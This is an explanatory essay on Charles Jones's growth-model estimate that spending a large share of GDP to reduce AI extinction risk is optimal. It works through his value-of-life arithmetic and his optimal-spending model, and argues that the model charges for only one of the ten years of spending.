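# How much of GDP to spend on reducing existential risk from AI: estimates from growth models

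## The question and the economic tools behind it

In economic models, existential risk from AI is the probability that AI causes human extinction. A few economists have asked what share of national income a country should spend each year to reduce that probability. They use models like those used for health spending and pandemics, in which income and the risk of dying are measured on the same scale.

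Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, brought attention to the question with *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to lower the risk is worthwhile in most of the scenarios he considers, even for people who place no value on future generations. In the United States, 1% of GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to an article for Stanford's business school (Gilson, 2026). Under Jones's central assumptions, the optimal amount is 15.8% of GDP, but in about a third of his simulations it is zero. He does not claim to know the exact amount, only that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". Jones wrote the paper before taking leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic, an AI developer, according to the newsletter Platypus Economics.

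### Building AI and making it safer

Jones assumes that AI will arrive and asks how much of its income society should put into mitigation spending, meaning resources taken from consumption to lower existential risk. He leaves mostly open what the money would buy. His August 2025 slides list two candidates, each with a question mark: safety research combined with a slower pace, and a shift towards narrow systems such as those for medical research.

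His 2024 paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, is about whether to build AI at all. In it, AI raises growth to 10% a year if nothing goes wrong but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone, and society must decide how large a chance to accept in return for the benefits. In the 2025 paper, AI arrives however much society spends, so its benefits are no longer a reason to accept the danger. Faster growth matters only because it affects how well people live if they survive. The 2025 question can therefore matter even to a reader who thinks nobody should build advanced AI, if someone will build it anyway. A finding that spending 1% of GDP on safety is worthwhile is not evidence that AI is worth its risks.

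### Consumption, well-being and time

Both papers use a representative agent, a single imagined person whose choices stand for those of the whole society. This leaves out any conflict over who pays and who benefits, which is a large simplification for most policies. It is perhaps a smaller one for extinction, because everyone would die, though the old would lose fewer years than the young.

The agent gets well-being, which economists call utility, from consumption, and each further dollar adds less than the one before. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility. Jones's illustration is the fourth flat-screen television. The standard formula is CRRA utility (for "constant relative risk aversion"):

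u(c) = ū + c^(1−θ) / (1−θ)

Here c is a year's consumption and θ sets how fast extra consumption loses its value. The worth of one more dollar is proportional to c^(−θ). Take somebody whose consumption rises from $50,000 to $100,000 a year. With θ = 2, the value Jones uses, an extra dollar is now worth a quarter of what it was; with θ = 3, an eighth. With θ = 1 the formula turns into a logarithm and the dollar keeps half its worth. (These are own calculations, as are all figures marked so below.)

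The constant ū sets how good it is to be alive compared with being dead, which counts as zero. Without it, the formula would rate death as better than life at θ = 2, because the second term is always negative. Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020), in *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, value one year of life at about six years' consumption. If today's consumption counts as 1 and θ is 2, ū has to be 7 (own calculation). A year of life at today's living standard then yields 6 units of well-being. Doubling consumption raises that to 6.5, quadrupling it raises it to 6.75, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7, whereas a second year of life at today's standard adds another 6. On this formula, people who are already comfortable should want more years far more than they want more goods, and most of the large numbers in this literature start from this result.

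The value of θ strongly affects whether building AI is worth the risk. In Jones's slides, the acceptable risk of extinction is 33% with logarithmic utility (θ = 1), but 2% or less when θ is 2 or 3, unless AI also lengthens lives. In the spending question, θ also limits how much to spend, because the more consumption people have already given up for safety, the more utility they lose by giving up another dollar.

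The model also needs a discount rate to compare present and future well-being, because mitigation costs money now and the years of life it protects come later. Jones uses a factor of 0.99 a year, a mild discount of 1%. A year of life ten years from now then counts for 0.90 of a year today, and one forty years from now counts for 0.67 (own calculation). This discount applies to well-being itself and is separate from the fact that richer people benefit less from an extra dollar. Jones adds that the same factor could include other threats to humanity, since a future that nuclear war or an asteroid may cut off anyway is worth somewhat less to protect.

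### The value of a statistical life

To weigh consumption against deaths, the models use a dollar value taken from government practice, the value of a statistical life (VSL). The VSL is the total amount people would pay for small risk reductions that add up to one expected death avoided. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a public explanation by the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives the usual example. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower their own chance of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. On average, one fewer person in the group would die that year. Together they would pay 100,000 × $100, so the VSL is $10 million.

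Economists infer the figure in the example from choices in which people trade money against small risks, such as taking a dangerous job for higher wages or buying smoke detectors and safety options for cars. It does not put a price on a particular person, and the EPA states explicitly that it does not measure what anyone would pay to prevent a certain death. The EPA's current default is based on 26 studies, 21 of them about wages and five in which researchers asked people directly about these tradeoffs.

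Regulators then use the VSL to decide which precautions are worth their cost. Platypus Economics estimates that airbags cost American car buyers about $6 billion a year and save roughly 5,000 lives, or $1.2 million per life. At a VSL of $10 million, airbags are well worth their cost.

Jones's round figure of $10 million is now on the low side. The Department of Transportation uses a VSL of $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which it keeps up to date. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses a central estimate of $14.1 million in 2025 dollars, according to Kearsley (2026), *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*. The EPA's default is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, or about $11.7 million today according to Lubin's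 *Trump team accused of lowering the value of a human life*.

In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the deaths prevented by its limits on fine particles and ozone, saying its past valuations were too uncertain, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). The decision covers only those two pollutants and does not change the values other departments use. Still, the VSL is an administrative convention as well as an estimate, and governments can change it or stop using it.

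### The $100,000 calculation

Jones's core argument applies the value of a statistical life (VSL) to extinction risk. If the VSL is $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth 1% of that, or $100,000 per person. American GDP per head is about $86,000, so the average American should be willing to give up more than a year's income to eliminate a 1% risk of extinction.

That looks impossible until one sees that the two numbers measure different things. Income is what a person gets in one year, while the VSL covers all the life the person has left, perhaps forty years or more. Nobody has to pay in a single year either. If the danger lies 10 to 20 years ahead, people can spread the cost over the time until then, and Jones arrives at 5–10% of income a year. With the higher values that US departments now use, the result goes up in proportion:

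| VSL | Worth of avoiding a 1% risk, per person | As a share of one year's GDP per head ($86,000) | Per year over 20 years | Per year over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million (Jones) | $100,000 | 116% | 5.8% | 11.6% |
| $11.7 million (EPA, from Lubin) | $117,000 | 136% | 6.8% | 13.6% |
| $14.1 million (HHS, from Kearsley) | $141,000 | 164% | 8.2% | 16.4% |
| $14.2 million (DOT) | $142,000 | 165% | 8.3% | 16.5% |

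*Jones reports the $100,000; all other results are own calculations, without discounting.*

These sums measure willingness to pay, which is the most people would give up for a stated reduction in risk, in this case its complete removal. They are an upper limit on spending. The sensible amount to spend depends on how much the spending reduces the risk, which this calculation leaves out. Jones notes the omission in his slides, where the line after the arithmetic reads "Incomplete so far: how effective is mitigation?"

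In a hypothetical example, a first programme costs $10,000 per person and halves the risk, from 1% to 0.5%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $50,000. A second programme also costs $10,000 but only lowers the risk from 0.5% to 0.45%, which is worth $5,000. Together they cost $20,000 and provide $55,000 of benefit, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even though the second programme fails one. The best policy is to buy only the first, which costs a tenth of the $100,000 that removing the whole risk would be worth. If no programme reduced the risk, the right amount to spend would be zero, however much people would pay to be safe. Jones's model of optimal mitigation spending finds the point at which to stop, and his "at least 1%" comes from that model, after allowing for spending that is less effective than hoped.

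The multiplication also applies the VSL outside the cases it comes from. EPA rules typically change a person's risk of dying by up to 1 in 1,000 per year. A 1% risk spread evenly over ten years would be at the top of that range, but Jones assumes the whole risk comes at a single moment and falls on everyone together. There are serious objections to using a price for small private risks in that case.

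### The Covid-19 benchmark

The Covid-19 pandemic led Jones to his question. The virus killed 1.3 million people in the United States, and he puts the mortality rate at around 0.3%. People responded by cutting back their economic activity, which reduced the country's GDP by nearly 4%. If a society "spent" that much in response to a 0.3% mortality risk, he argues, comparable spending to reduce the risk from AI could make sense, since many experts think that risk is at least as large.

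He writes that the comparison has many limitations and that he does not want to dwell on it. The pandemic was relatively short, whereas mitigation spending in his model continues for a decade or so, and there is little sense that 4% was the right amount. The 4% figure reflects what people did in an emergency, some of it under government orders, and they may have done too much or too little.

Another problem is that the 0.3% counts the deaths that happened despite the response. The lost output should be compared with the deaths it prevented, which nobody can count directly. An early study from Imperial College London projected a death rate of 0.81% without any mitigation. If that was right, the precautions and everything else that held the virus back, including vaccines, lowered the death rate by about half a percentage point (own calculation). If the projection was too high, as some later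 evidence suggested, giving up 4% of output prevented fewer deaths.

Hall and colleagues asked in 2020 what society *would* pay to avoid COVID-19 deaths, which is closer to the AI problem. Their approximation multiplies the death rate by the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, and by the years of life each victim loses. They used a death rate of 0.44% from a study in Indiana, a value of 6, and 14.5 lost years, because most of the victims were old. This gives 38% of one year's consumption. However, the calculation treats every dollar given up as equally painful, when each further dollar hurts more as consumption falls. With CRRA utility and θ = 2, the answer falls to 28%. At the Imperial College death rate, the same correction lowers it from 70% to 41%.

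Jones's 2025 paper cites this result as 28% of GDP, but the original figure is 28% of a year's consumption. That is around 18% of GDP (own calculation), using Jones's US figures of $56,000 of consumption and $85,000 of GDP per head. The figure is also a maximum, for avoiding every death from the virus, so it should be compared with the $100,000 and not with the 1%. Hall and colleagues list many omissions, including illness among survivors, lost schooling and the heavier burden on low earners.

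The correction for diminishing marginal utility applies to the AI calculation too. A VSL of $10 million is about 180 times a year's consumption, so by simple multiplication, avoiding a 1% risk is worth 1.8 years of consumption. Under the formula of Hall and colleagues, people who had to pay within one year would give up at most 64% of that year's consumption; over ten years, they would give up about 15% a year, compared with 18% if the 1.8 years were simply divided by ten (own calculations, again without discounting). The gap is smaller over ten years because spreading out the payments makes the sacrifice easier to bear.

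Accounting for age, by contrast, raises the estimate. The average person who died of Covid-19 lost 14.5 years of life, while the average American would lose about forty to extinction. Using forty years in the same formula, with the death rate still at 0.44%, raises the most that society would pay from 28% to 51% of a year's consumption (own calculation).

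## Jones's model of optimal mitigation spending

The $100,000 calculation leaves out how far the money lowers the risk, and Jones adds this in his 2025 model.

Jones circulated a preliminary draft in January 2025, and a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper followed in March. The final version, Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, is chapter 16 of Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2026), *The Economics of Transformative AI*, which the NBER dates to 2025. The January and March drafts have the same equations and the same central result of 15.8% of GDP, but the March wording is more careful. In January Jones wrote that investing at least 1% of GDP a year "is optimal" in most scenarios. In March, and again in the published abstract, he wrote that it "can be justified".

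Jones went on leave from Stanford to The Anthropic Institute, a research arm of Anthropic, according to *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*, an article by SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research. SIEPR described the leave as recent in 2026, more than a year after the 15.8% figure first appeared.

### The decision

Jones imagines a representative agent with income y, who divides it between consumption c and mitigation spending x. The choice covers one period of T years, the time of perils. At the end of the period humanity dies out with probability δ(x) or survives, and more spending makes extinction less likely. The agent chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

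u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) · β · V, where c + x = y

The first term is the well-being from consumption in the first period. V is the well-being from all later years, which people enjoy only if they survive, and β discounts V because those years are in the future. Death counts as zero well-being. Spending more on mitigation lowers the first term and raises the chance of getting the second.

In the model, the danger from AI comes once, at a known date. People who survive it face no further risk from AI and can consume all their income again. This makes mitigation spending attractive, because people pay for a limited time and protect all the years that follow.

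Income is also fixed in advance. It may grow quickly because of AI, but the agent's spending does not change it, so the only cost of safety in the model is the consumption that people give up. That fits a research programme well, but it fits less well with slowing AI development, which Jones lists as one possible use of the money. A slowdown would also deprive people of some of the income that AI would have brought them earlier, and the model leaves out that loss.

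Finally, the agent decides for everybody. The risk depends on the total spending of N people who each contribute x. Someone acting alone would pay the full contribution but barely lower the risk, so the calculation makes sense only for a group that can commit all its members to pay. Jones does not specify who that would be, as the economist Judith Chevalier points out in her comment on the chapter, *Existential AI risk* (2025). She suggests national governments. Jones argues that AI labs impose large costs on outsiders, and he asks whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that run AI, to fund safety research.

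### The condition for the best amount

Suppose the agent already spends x and considers spending slightly more. Each extra dollar costs u′(c), the well-being that a dollar of consumption would have given. It also lowers the probability of extinction by −δ′(x), which is a positive number because the risk falls as spending rises. That reduction is worth βV, the discounted value of the future it protects. If the benefit is larger than the cost, the agent should spend more, and if it is smaller, less. At the best amount the two are equal:

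u′(c) = −δ′(x) · β · V

Economists call this the first-order condition. Jones rearranges it so that each part has a meaning that one can try to estimate. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing them by u′(c) · c leaves x/c on the left. If s is the share of income that goes to mitigation, x/c is the same as s/(1 − s). Multiplying and dividing the right-hand side by δ(x) then gives:

s/(1 − s) = [−δ′(x) · x/δ(x)] × δ(x) × [βV/(u′(c) · c)]

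The expression in the first bracket is the elasticity of the risk with respect to spending, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks an elasticity of at least 0.01 is plausible. With an elasticity of 0.01, a 1% increase in spending would lower a 1% risk to 0.9999%.

The middle factor is the risk that remains at the chosen level of spending. Jones takes 1% over the next two decades as a reasonable benchmark.

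The last bracket measures the value of the remaining life in years of consumption. Jones divides a VSL of $10 million by American consumption of $56,000 per person and gets about 180. He expects the true figure to be higher if AI makes people richer. Multiplying the three numbers gives

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

and a share s of almost exactly the same size. Jones concludes in the March draft that it "could be optimal" to spend at least 1.8% of GDP. In January he had written that it "is likely optimal".

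The 1.8% is more an illustration than an estimate. Jones puts a question mark after both the elasticity and the risk, and also gets 1.8% from an elasticity of 0.1 and a risk of 0.1% in slides for a July 2025 NBER meeting. The two elasticities differ by a factor of ten, as do the two risks, and the evidence is too thin to choose between the pairs.

Jones also briefly mentions a circularity. The elasticity, the remaining risk and the value of a dollar of consumption all depend on how much people spend, so one cannot fix them first and then use them to calculate the optimal amount. At zero spending, the elasticity is zero because a 1% increase from zero is still zero, so an elasticity of 0.01 assumes that there is already some spending. To find the optimal amount, Jones has to specify how the risk responds to every level of spending.

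### How spending lowers the risk

Jones assumes this relationship:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0 · exp(−αNx)

The baseline risk δ0 is the probability of extinction with no spending, and the mitigable share φ is the fraction of that risk that unlimited spending could remove. The first term is the risk that spending cannot reduce. The second term shrinks as spending rises, at a rate set by αN.

With an exponential function, each additional dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining mitigable risk, so spending reduces risk most at the start and steadily less after that. Diminishing returns are a common assumption about research and prevention, because people are thought to try the most promising measures first. Jones does not derive this assumption from evidence about AI safety.

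The number αN has no obvious everyday meaning, so Jones sets it indirectly. He asks what fraction of the mitigable risk would disappear if society spent one full year's GDP on mitigation, and calls this fraction ξ, the effectiveness of spending. Spread over a period of T years, one year's GDP is a share 1/T of income in each year. The fraction of the mitigable risk left after that spending is exp(−αN/T), and by definition it must equal 1 − ξ. Taking logarithms gives

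αN = −T · ln(1 − ξ)

With T = 10 and ξ = 0.5, αN is 10 × 0.693 = 6.93. In Jones's baseline, the total risk is 1%, half of which is mitigable. Spending one year's GDP halves the mitigable part, which lowers the total risk from 1% to 0.75%, as Jones says in his August 2025 slides. A second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625% and a third to about 0.56%, but no amount of spending would lower it below 0.5% (own calculations).

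These are the values Jones uses in the baseline:

| Parameter | Baseline value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk, δ0 | 1% | Midpoint of a range from 0% to 2%, which Jones calls relatively conservative |
| Mitigable share, φ | 0.5 | Midpoint of the whole possible range |
| Effectiveness, ξ | 0.5 | Approximate midpoint of a range from 0 to 0.99 |
| Value of remaining life | 180 years of consumption | VSL of $10 million, divided by $56,000 |
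| Time of perils, T | 10 years | Jones's judgement, given recent progress in AI |
| Curvature of utility, θ | 2 | Conventional assumption |
| Discount factor | 0.99 a year | Conventional assumption |
| Weight on future generations | 0 | Deliberately selfish starting point |

Some of these values have better evidence behind them than others. The value of life is based on decades of research into wages and safety. For the baseline risk, Jones can cite a survey by Grace and colleagues (2024), in which the median AI researcher answered 5% or 10% depending on the question, so 1% is low by comparison. He has no data for φ and ξ. He chose ranges that cover nearly every possible value and took the middle. He lists "What evidence is there on the effectiveness of mitigation spending?" among the open questions at the end of his July slides.

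Such evidence is hard to find because ξ is defined by the effect of spending a full year's GDP. American GDP is about $31 trillion a year, and nobody has run a safety programme close to that size. Even a researcher who knew exactly what the first few billion dollars had achieved would have to extrapolate a very long way to estimate ξ.

Jones's model gives future generations zero weight, but this is easy to change by adding a term for their welfare to V. The rest of the model would stay the same.

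### Solving the baseline

To find the optimal share, Jones combines the first-order condition with the risk function. The slope of the risk function is −δ′(x) = αN · φδ0 · exp(−αNx). Putting this into the condition and moving the exponential to the other side gives

exp(αNx) = αN · φδ0 · βV/u′(c)

Jones chooses units in which today's income per person is 1, so x is the share of income spent on mitigation and consumption is c = 1 − x. With θ = 2, the marginal utility of consumption is u′(c) = 1/(1 − x)², so dividing by it means multiplying by (1 − x)².

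Jones adjusts the value of life twice, because the agent pays now and the danger comes ten years later. The $10 million is for a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live. When the risk is realised, this person will have 30 years left, so Jones reduces the value in proportion, to $7.5 million, or 135 years of consumption. He then multiplies it by 0.99 for each of the ten years (0.904 in total), which leaves about 122 years of consumption, rounded to 120 in his explanations. The reduction for age appears only in a footnote and an example, but it is needed to reproduce his result. Without it, the optimal share would be 18.9% (own calculation).

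The constant ū in the utility formula drops out because Jones takes the value of being alive directly from the VSL. The only remaining effect of θ is that each additional dollar of spending reduces utility by more than the one before.

The numbers on the right-hand side are now 6.93 × 0.5 × 1% × 122 = 4.23, and the equation becomes

exp(6.93x) = 4.23 · (1 − x)²

No formula gives x directly, but one can find it by trying values:

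| Share of income spent, x | Left side, exp(6.93x) | Right side, 4.23(1 − x)² | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 4.23 | 1.00% |
| 5% | 1.41 | 3.82 | 0.85% |
| 10% | 2.00 | 3.43 | 0.75% |
| 15.8% | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.67% |
| 20% | 4.00 | 2.71 | 0.63% |
| 40% | 16.00 | 1.52 | 0.53% |

*Own calculations from Jones's equation and baseline values. The 15.8% and the remaining risk of 0.67% match his published results.*

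Dividing the right side by the left gives the benefit, in dollars, of spending one more dollar. In the model, the first dollar spent returns $4.23. One more dollar returns about $1.70 when spending is at 10% of income, and 68 cents when it is at 20%. Spending is optimal when one more dollar returns exactly $1. This happens at only one level of spending, because the left side always rises with spending and the right side always falls.

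At the optimum, people spend 15.8% of GDP a year and eliminate two-thirds of the risk that spending can remove. Spending can remove only half of the total risk, so two-thirds of the total remains. For the United States, this means spending about $4.9 trillion a year (own calculation) to lower the probability of extinction by a third of a percentage point.

The solution also shows why the rough product of 1.8% was too low. At the optimum, the elasticity is 0.275, the remaining risk is 0.67%, and a life is worth about 103 years of consumption. The last figure is below 122 because people who have already given up much of their consumption value their remaining dollars more. The product is 0.188, which corresponds to a share of 15.8% (own calculations, except for the elasticity and the remaining risk). The other two factors are smaller than in the rough version, so the whole increase comes from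 the elasticity. It is more than 27 times the 0.01 that Jones first suggested as a minimum, and its value follows from his assumptions about φ and ξ. The 15.8% therefore does not hold if 0.01 is a realistic value and not merely a cautious minimum.

A smaller point is that Jones's 180 is a ratio to consumption per person, while he reports the results as shares of GDP. Consumption and GDP are equal in his model when nobody spends on mitigation, because the model has no investment or government. In the United States, consumption is lower than GDP, and dividing $10 million by GDP per person of $85,000 gives only 118 (own calculation).

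Jones concludes his August slides by saying it is "straightforward to justify" spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion. This is much less than 15.8%, which he does not offer as a budget proposal. He interprets x as a share of GDP that people pay in each year of the ten-year period, but he also calls it a "one-time investment" in his slides. The next section tests whether the model includes the cost of all ten years.

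### The shortcut formula

Jones also gives an approximate solution that one can work out by hand:

s ≈ willingness to pay − 1/(ξT)

Willingness to pay here is the expected value of the lives lost to the mitigable part of the risk, as a share of one year's GDP. With the rounded value of life, it is 0.5 × 1% × 120, or 60%. The second term, a deduction for the limited effectiveness of spending, is 1/5, or 20%, when ξ = 0.5 and T = 10. Subtracting it gives optimal spending of 40% of GDP.

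That is two and a half times the exact answer. Jones writes that the approximations no longer hold for such large amounts, and the table shows the size of the error. At 40% of GDP, the left side of the equation is more than ten times the right side, so one more dollar of spending would return less than ten cents.

To get the shortcut, Jones replaces exp(αNx) with 1 + αNx, which understates how quickly spending becomes less productive. He also treats the value of a dollar as constant, although people who had given up 40% of their income would miss the next dollar more than they missed the first. Both simplifications make spending look better than it is. A third simplification, replacing αN (6.93) with ξT (5), makes spending look less effective.

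With the correct αN and a willingness to pay of 61%, the linear formula would put optimal spending at 47% of GDP. Restoring the exponential, which accounts for diminishing returns to safety spending, lowers this to 21%. Restoring only the rising value of a dollar as spending reduces consumption lowers it to 22%. With both corrections, the answer is 15.8% (own calculations), so the two matter about equally in the baseline.

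The shortcut is more accurate when the optimal amount is small. If the baseline risk is 0.5%, it gives about 10% of GDP, compared with an exact 8.3%. It is most useful for seeing why the optimal amounts are so large. When willingness to pay is 60% of GDP, optimal spending is small only if mitigation is quite ineffective.

### When the best amount is zero

Mitigation can be that ineffective. In the model the first dollar is always the most productive and costs people the least well-being. If the first dollar is not worth spending, no later one is. Jones therefore only has to compare the two sides of the first-order condition at x = 0. The optimal amount is zero when

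αN · φδ0 · βV/u′(y) < 1

or, replacing αN with ξT again, when

ξT × willingness to pay < 1

In the baseline, the second version gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1. Jones points out that if φ or ξ were five times smaller, the result would be 0.6 and people should spend nothing. The same would be true if the baseline risk were 0.1% instead of 1%. Only the product matters, so the optimal spending is zero both when a risk is too small to justify spending and when it is serious but money can't reduce it.

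The exact condition for zero spending is somewhat harder to meet than the simplified one, because αN is 6.93 in the baseline and ξT is only 5. Changing one parameter at a time from the baseline, the optimal amount falls to zero below these values:

| Parameter | Baseline | Zero below (exact condition) | Zero below (simplified condition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk, δ0 | 1% | 0.24% | 0.33% |
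| Mitigable share, φ | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Effectiveness, ξ | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $2.4 million | $3.3 million |

*Own calculations from Jones's two versions of the condition.*

The simplified condition can wrongly imply that no spending is worthwhile. It does so at a baseline risk of 0.3%, the death rate from Covid-19 that Jones uses as his benchmark. Under the exact condition, the first dollar returns $1.27 and the optimal share is 2.7% of GDP (own calculations), which is more than $800 billion a year in the United States.

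The optimal share of GDP rises abruptly near the threshold, from zero at a baseline risk of 0.24% to well over 1% at a risk of 0.3%. Jones notes that optimal spending changes very steeply with the main parameters, so a map of the cases with zero spending looks almost the same as a map of those with spending below 0.5% of GDP. In this model, if any spending is worthwhile, a large programme usually is too.

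That conclusion depends on the exponential form. If safety research achieved little until it reached a certain size, for example because it needed its own large computing centres, the first dollar could be wasted even though a large programme was worth its cost. One would then have to compare whole programmes with each other and with spending nothing, rather than test only the first dollar.

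## Whether the model charges for every year of spending

Jones's baseline spending of 15.8% of GDP a year adds up to 1.58 years of GDP over the ten years, or about $136,000 per person. In return, each person's risk of dying falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at a VSL of $10 million. The programme therefore costs four times as much as it is worth. (Figures from here to the end of the section are own calculations from the March 2025 version of the paper, unless the text attributes them to someone.)

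Spending 15.8% of GDP a year would not be worthwhile even if it removed all of the risk that spending can remove, which is half a percentage point. By Jones's figure, people would pay at most 60% of one year's GDP for that reduction, or 6% a year for ten years. The optimal amount cannot exceed the most people would pay for the best possible result, yet 15.8% is more than two and a half times that limit.

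Jones avoids this problem in the paper's introduction and conclusion by dividing the $100,000 by the number of years. He concludes that if the danger is ten years away, avoiding the whole 1% risk is worth a little over 10% of GDP a year. But in the model, the optimal policy is to spend 15.8% a year to avoid a third of that risk.

### One year or ten

The cause is a mismatch of units. Jones sets income equal to 1, but the 1 stands for different amounts in different parts of the calculation.

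When he sets the effectiveness of spending, he treats x = 1 as the income of the whole ten-year period. In a footnote, he equates one year's GDP with x = 1/T, which is 0.1 in the baseline. An x of 0.158 then corresponds to 15.8% of ten years' GDP, so it buys as much safety as 1.58 years of GDP can.

He measures the value of life in units of one year's consumption, so a life valued at $10 million is worth 180. If the unit were ten years' consumption here too, the same life would be worth 18, or 12.2 instead of 122 after the adjustments for age and discounting.

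The first-order condition therefore compares the benefit of ten years of payments with the cost of one. At 15.8%, the loss of well-being in a single year equals 0.19 years of today's consumption, and the reduction in risk is worth 0.41 years. The benefit would be about twice the cost if people paid for only one year, but they pay for ten, so the cost is 1.9 years of consumption, more than four times the benefit.

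The same mismatch affects Jones's test for zero spending, ξT × willingness to pay < 1. Removing the fraction ξ of the mitigable risk costs a full year's GDP whether people pay it in one year or spread it over twenty, so T should not appear in the test. Without T, the baseline gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which is below 1, where Jones gets 3. His shortcut formula subtracts 20% of ten years' GDP from 60% of one year's GDP. Measured against ten years' GDP, this is 6% minus 20%, which is negative, so the best amount is zero.

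The model does count the cost correctly if x is the "one-time investment" of Jones's August 2025 slides, meaning that people pay 15.8% of a single year's GDP and never pay again. But a full year's GDP is then x = 1, and since Jones assumes that spending this much removes 50% of the mitigable risk, αN has to be 0.69 instead of 6.93. Getting 15.8% again would require assuming that it removes 99.9%.

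### Later versions and comments

The footnote is already in the January 2025 draft. The August slides have the same formula for αN, willingness to pay of 60% and simulation results. In January 2026, Gilson still reported an average of slightly more than 8% of GDP across the simulations. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, slides from May, Jones (2026) repeats the figure of 5% a year over two decades and refers to the paper for the effectiveness of mitigation. None of these mentions a correction. The 5% figure doesn't need one, because Jones divides by the number of years to get it.

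In the published abstract, Jones still says that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most scenarios. Readers who use the published chapter should check whether he still measures income over ten years in one place and over one year in the other.

The economists who discussed the paper did not raise the problem either, but Chevalier's method avoids it. She calculates the value of life implied by spending on asteroid defence by dividing the programme's total cost by the number of American lives it can be expected to save over ten years. Applied to Jones's baseline, this method gives a cost of about $41 million per expected death avoided, compared with the $7.5 million benchmark she takes from Jones.

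Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, noticed a large gap between two of the paper's amounts per person. On one slide of his *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, the intuitive approach gives 0.01 × $100,000, or $1,000, which he marks with two question marks. The baseline calibration gives 16% of $86,000, or almost $14,000. He does not say why they differ.

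Most of that gap comes from the elasticity rather than the number of years. The $1,000 is based on an elasticity of 0.01, while the elasticity in Jones's solution is 0.275. Lashkari's comparison is therefore not evidence of the mismatch, but it does help show how the mismatch affects Jones's rough estimate of 1.8% of GDP, because the $1,000 is the same estimate in dollars. The $1,000 is derived from the value of a whole life, so it has to cover all the payments, which makes it $100 a year for ten years. In the same way, the 1.8% of GDP becomes 0.18%, or roughly $56 billion a year in the United States.

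### The baseline with every year charged

The model is easy to repair. If people give up a share x of their income in each of T years, they lose the well-being from a dollar of consumption T times, and the first-order condition becomes

T · u′(c) = −δ′(x) · β · V

Everything else stays as it was, including the value of life of 122 years of consumption. Putting in the risk function and dividing by T gives

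exp(αNx) = −ln(1 − ξ) · φδ0 · 122 · (1 − x)²

αN is still 6.93 on the left side, because ten years of payments buy as much safety as before. On the right side, αN is replaced by −ln(1 − ξ), which is 0.693. At zero spending, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.693 × 0.5 × 1% × 122 = 0.42. The first dollar therefore returns 42 cents, compared with $4.23 under Jones's accounting. Later dollars return less, so the optimal share is zero.

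One can check this without the equation. In the baseline, spending a full year's GDP lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, but it costs $86,000 per person. The first dollars spent reduce risk somewhat more than the average dollar, but not nearly enough to justify their cost.

Moderate changes to the value of life or to discounting do not change the answer. Discounting the later payments at 1% a year raises the return on the first dollar from 42 to 44 cents. With the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life (VSL) of $14.2 million, the return is 60 cents. Without Jones's two reductions to the value of life, for age and for discounting, it is 62 cents, or 89 cents if the higher VSL is also used.

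Jones also reports eleven cases that each change one assumption, and in all of them his optimal share is above 5% of GDP. When the model charges for every year of spending, the optimal share falls to zero in ten of the eleven. Of those ten, the case that comes closest to justifying any spending is the one in which spending a full year's GDP removes 80% of the mitigable risk. The first dollar there returns 98 cents. In the eleventh case, people also care about one future generation as large as the present one, and the optimal share falls from 29.5% to 4.9%.

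Charging for every year of spending also changes the simulation results. Jones draws the parameters at random from wide ranges, with a baseline risk of up to 2%, and finds that some spending is worthwhile in two-thirds of the draws. If every year is charged, that share falls to about 15%. (This figure is an approximate calculation over his ranges. With his own accounting, the same method gives zero spending in 33% of draws, as he reports.) If the risk can be as high as 10%, as in another of his simulations, the share is about half, compared with 87% in his results. His claim that spending is worthwhile in "most of the scenarios" therefore fails for his baseline range of risks.

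### The optimal share at higher risks

In the baseline, charging for all ten years of spending divides the return on the first dollar by ten. A tenfold increase in risk exactly offsets this, so each of Jones's baseline results still holds, but at ten times the risk he gives for it.

| Baseline risk, δ0 | Return on the first dollar, every year charged | Optimal share, every year charged | Optimal share, Jones's accounting |
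|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.42 | 0% | 15.8% |
| 2% | $0.85 | 0% | 23.2% |
| 3% | $1.27 | 2.7% | 27.4% |
| 5% | $2.12 | 8.3% | 32.6% |
| 10% | $4.23 | 15.8% | 39.5% |

*Own calculations from the March 2025 equations, with all other parameters at their baseline values. The 15.8% and 23.2% in the last column match Jones's published results.*

Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%, so a government that believed the risk was 2% would spend nothing. Above that threshold, the optimal share still rises steeply, to 1% of GDP at a risk of about 2.6% and 2.7% of GDP at 3%, so it matters a great deal whether the risk is 2% or 3%.

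So the repaired model still recommends very large spending at the risks that many experts give. It recommends 8.3% of GDP for a risk of 5% and 15.8% for a risk of 10%, the two median answers in the survey that Jones cites. But it no longer supports the argument that made his paper striking, that one can think the risk is only 1%, care only about people alive today, and still want to spend a large part of national income on reducing it.

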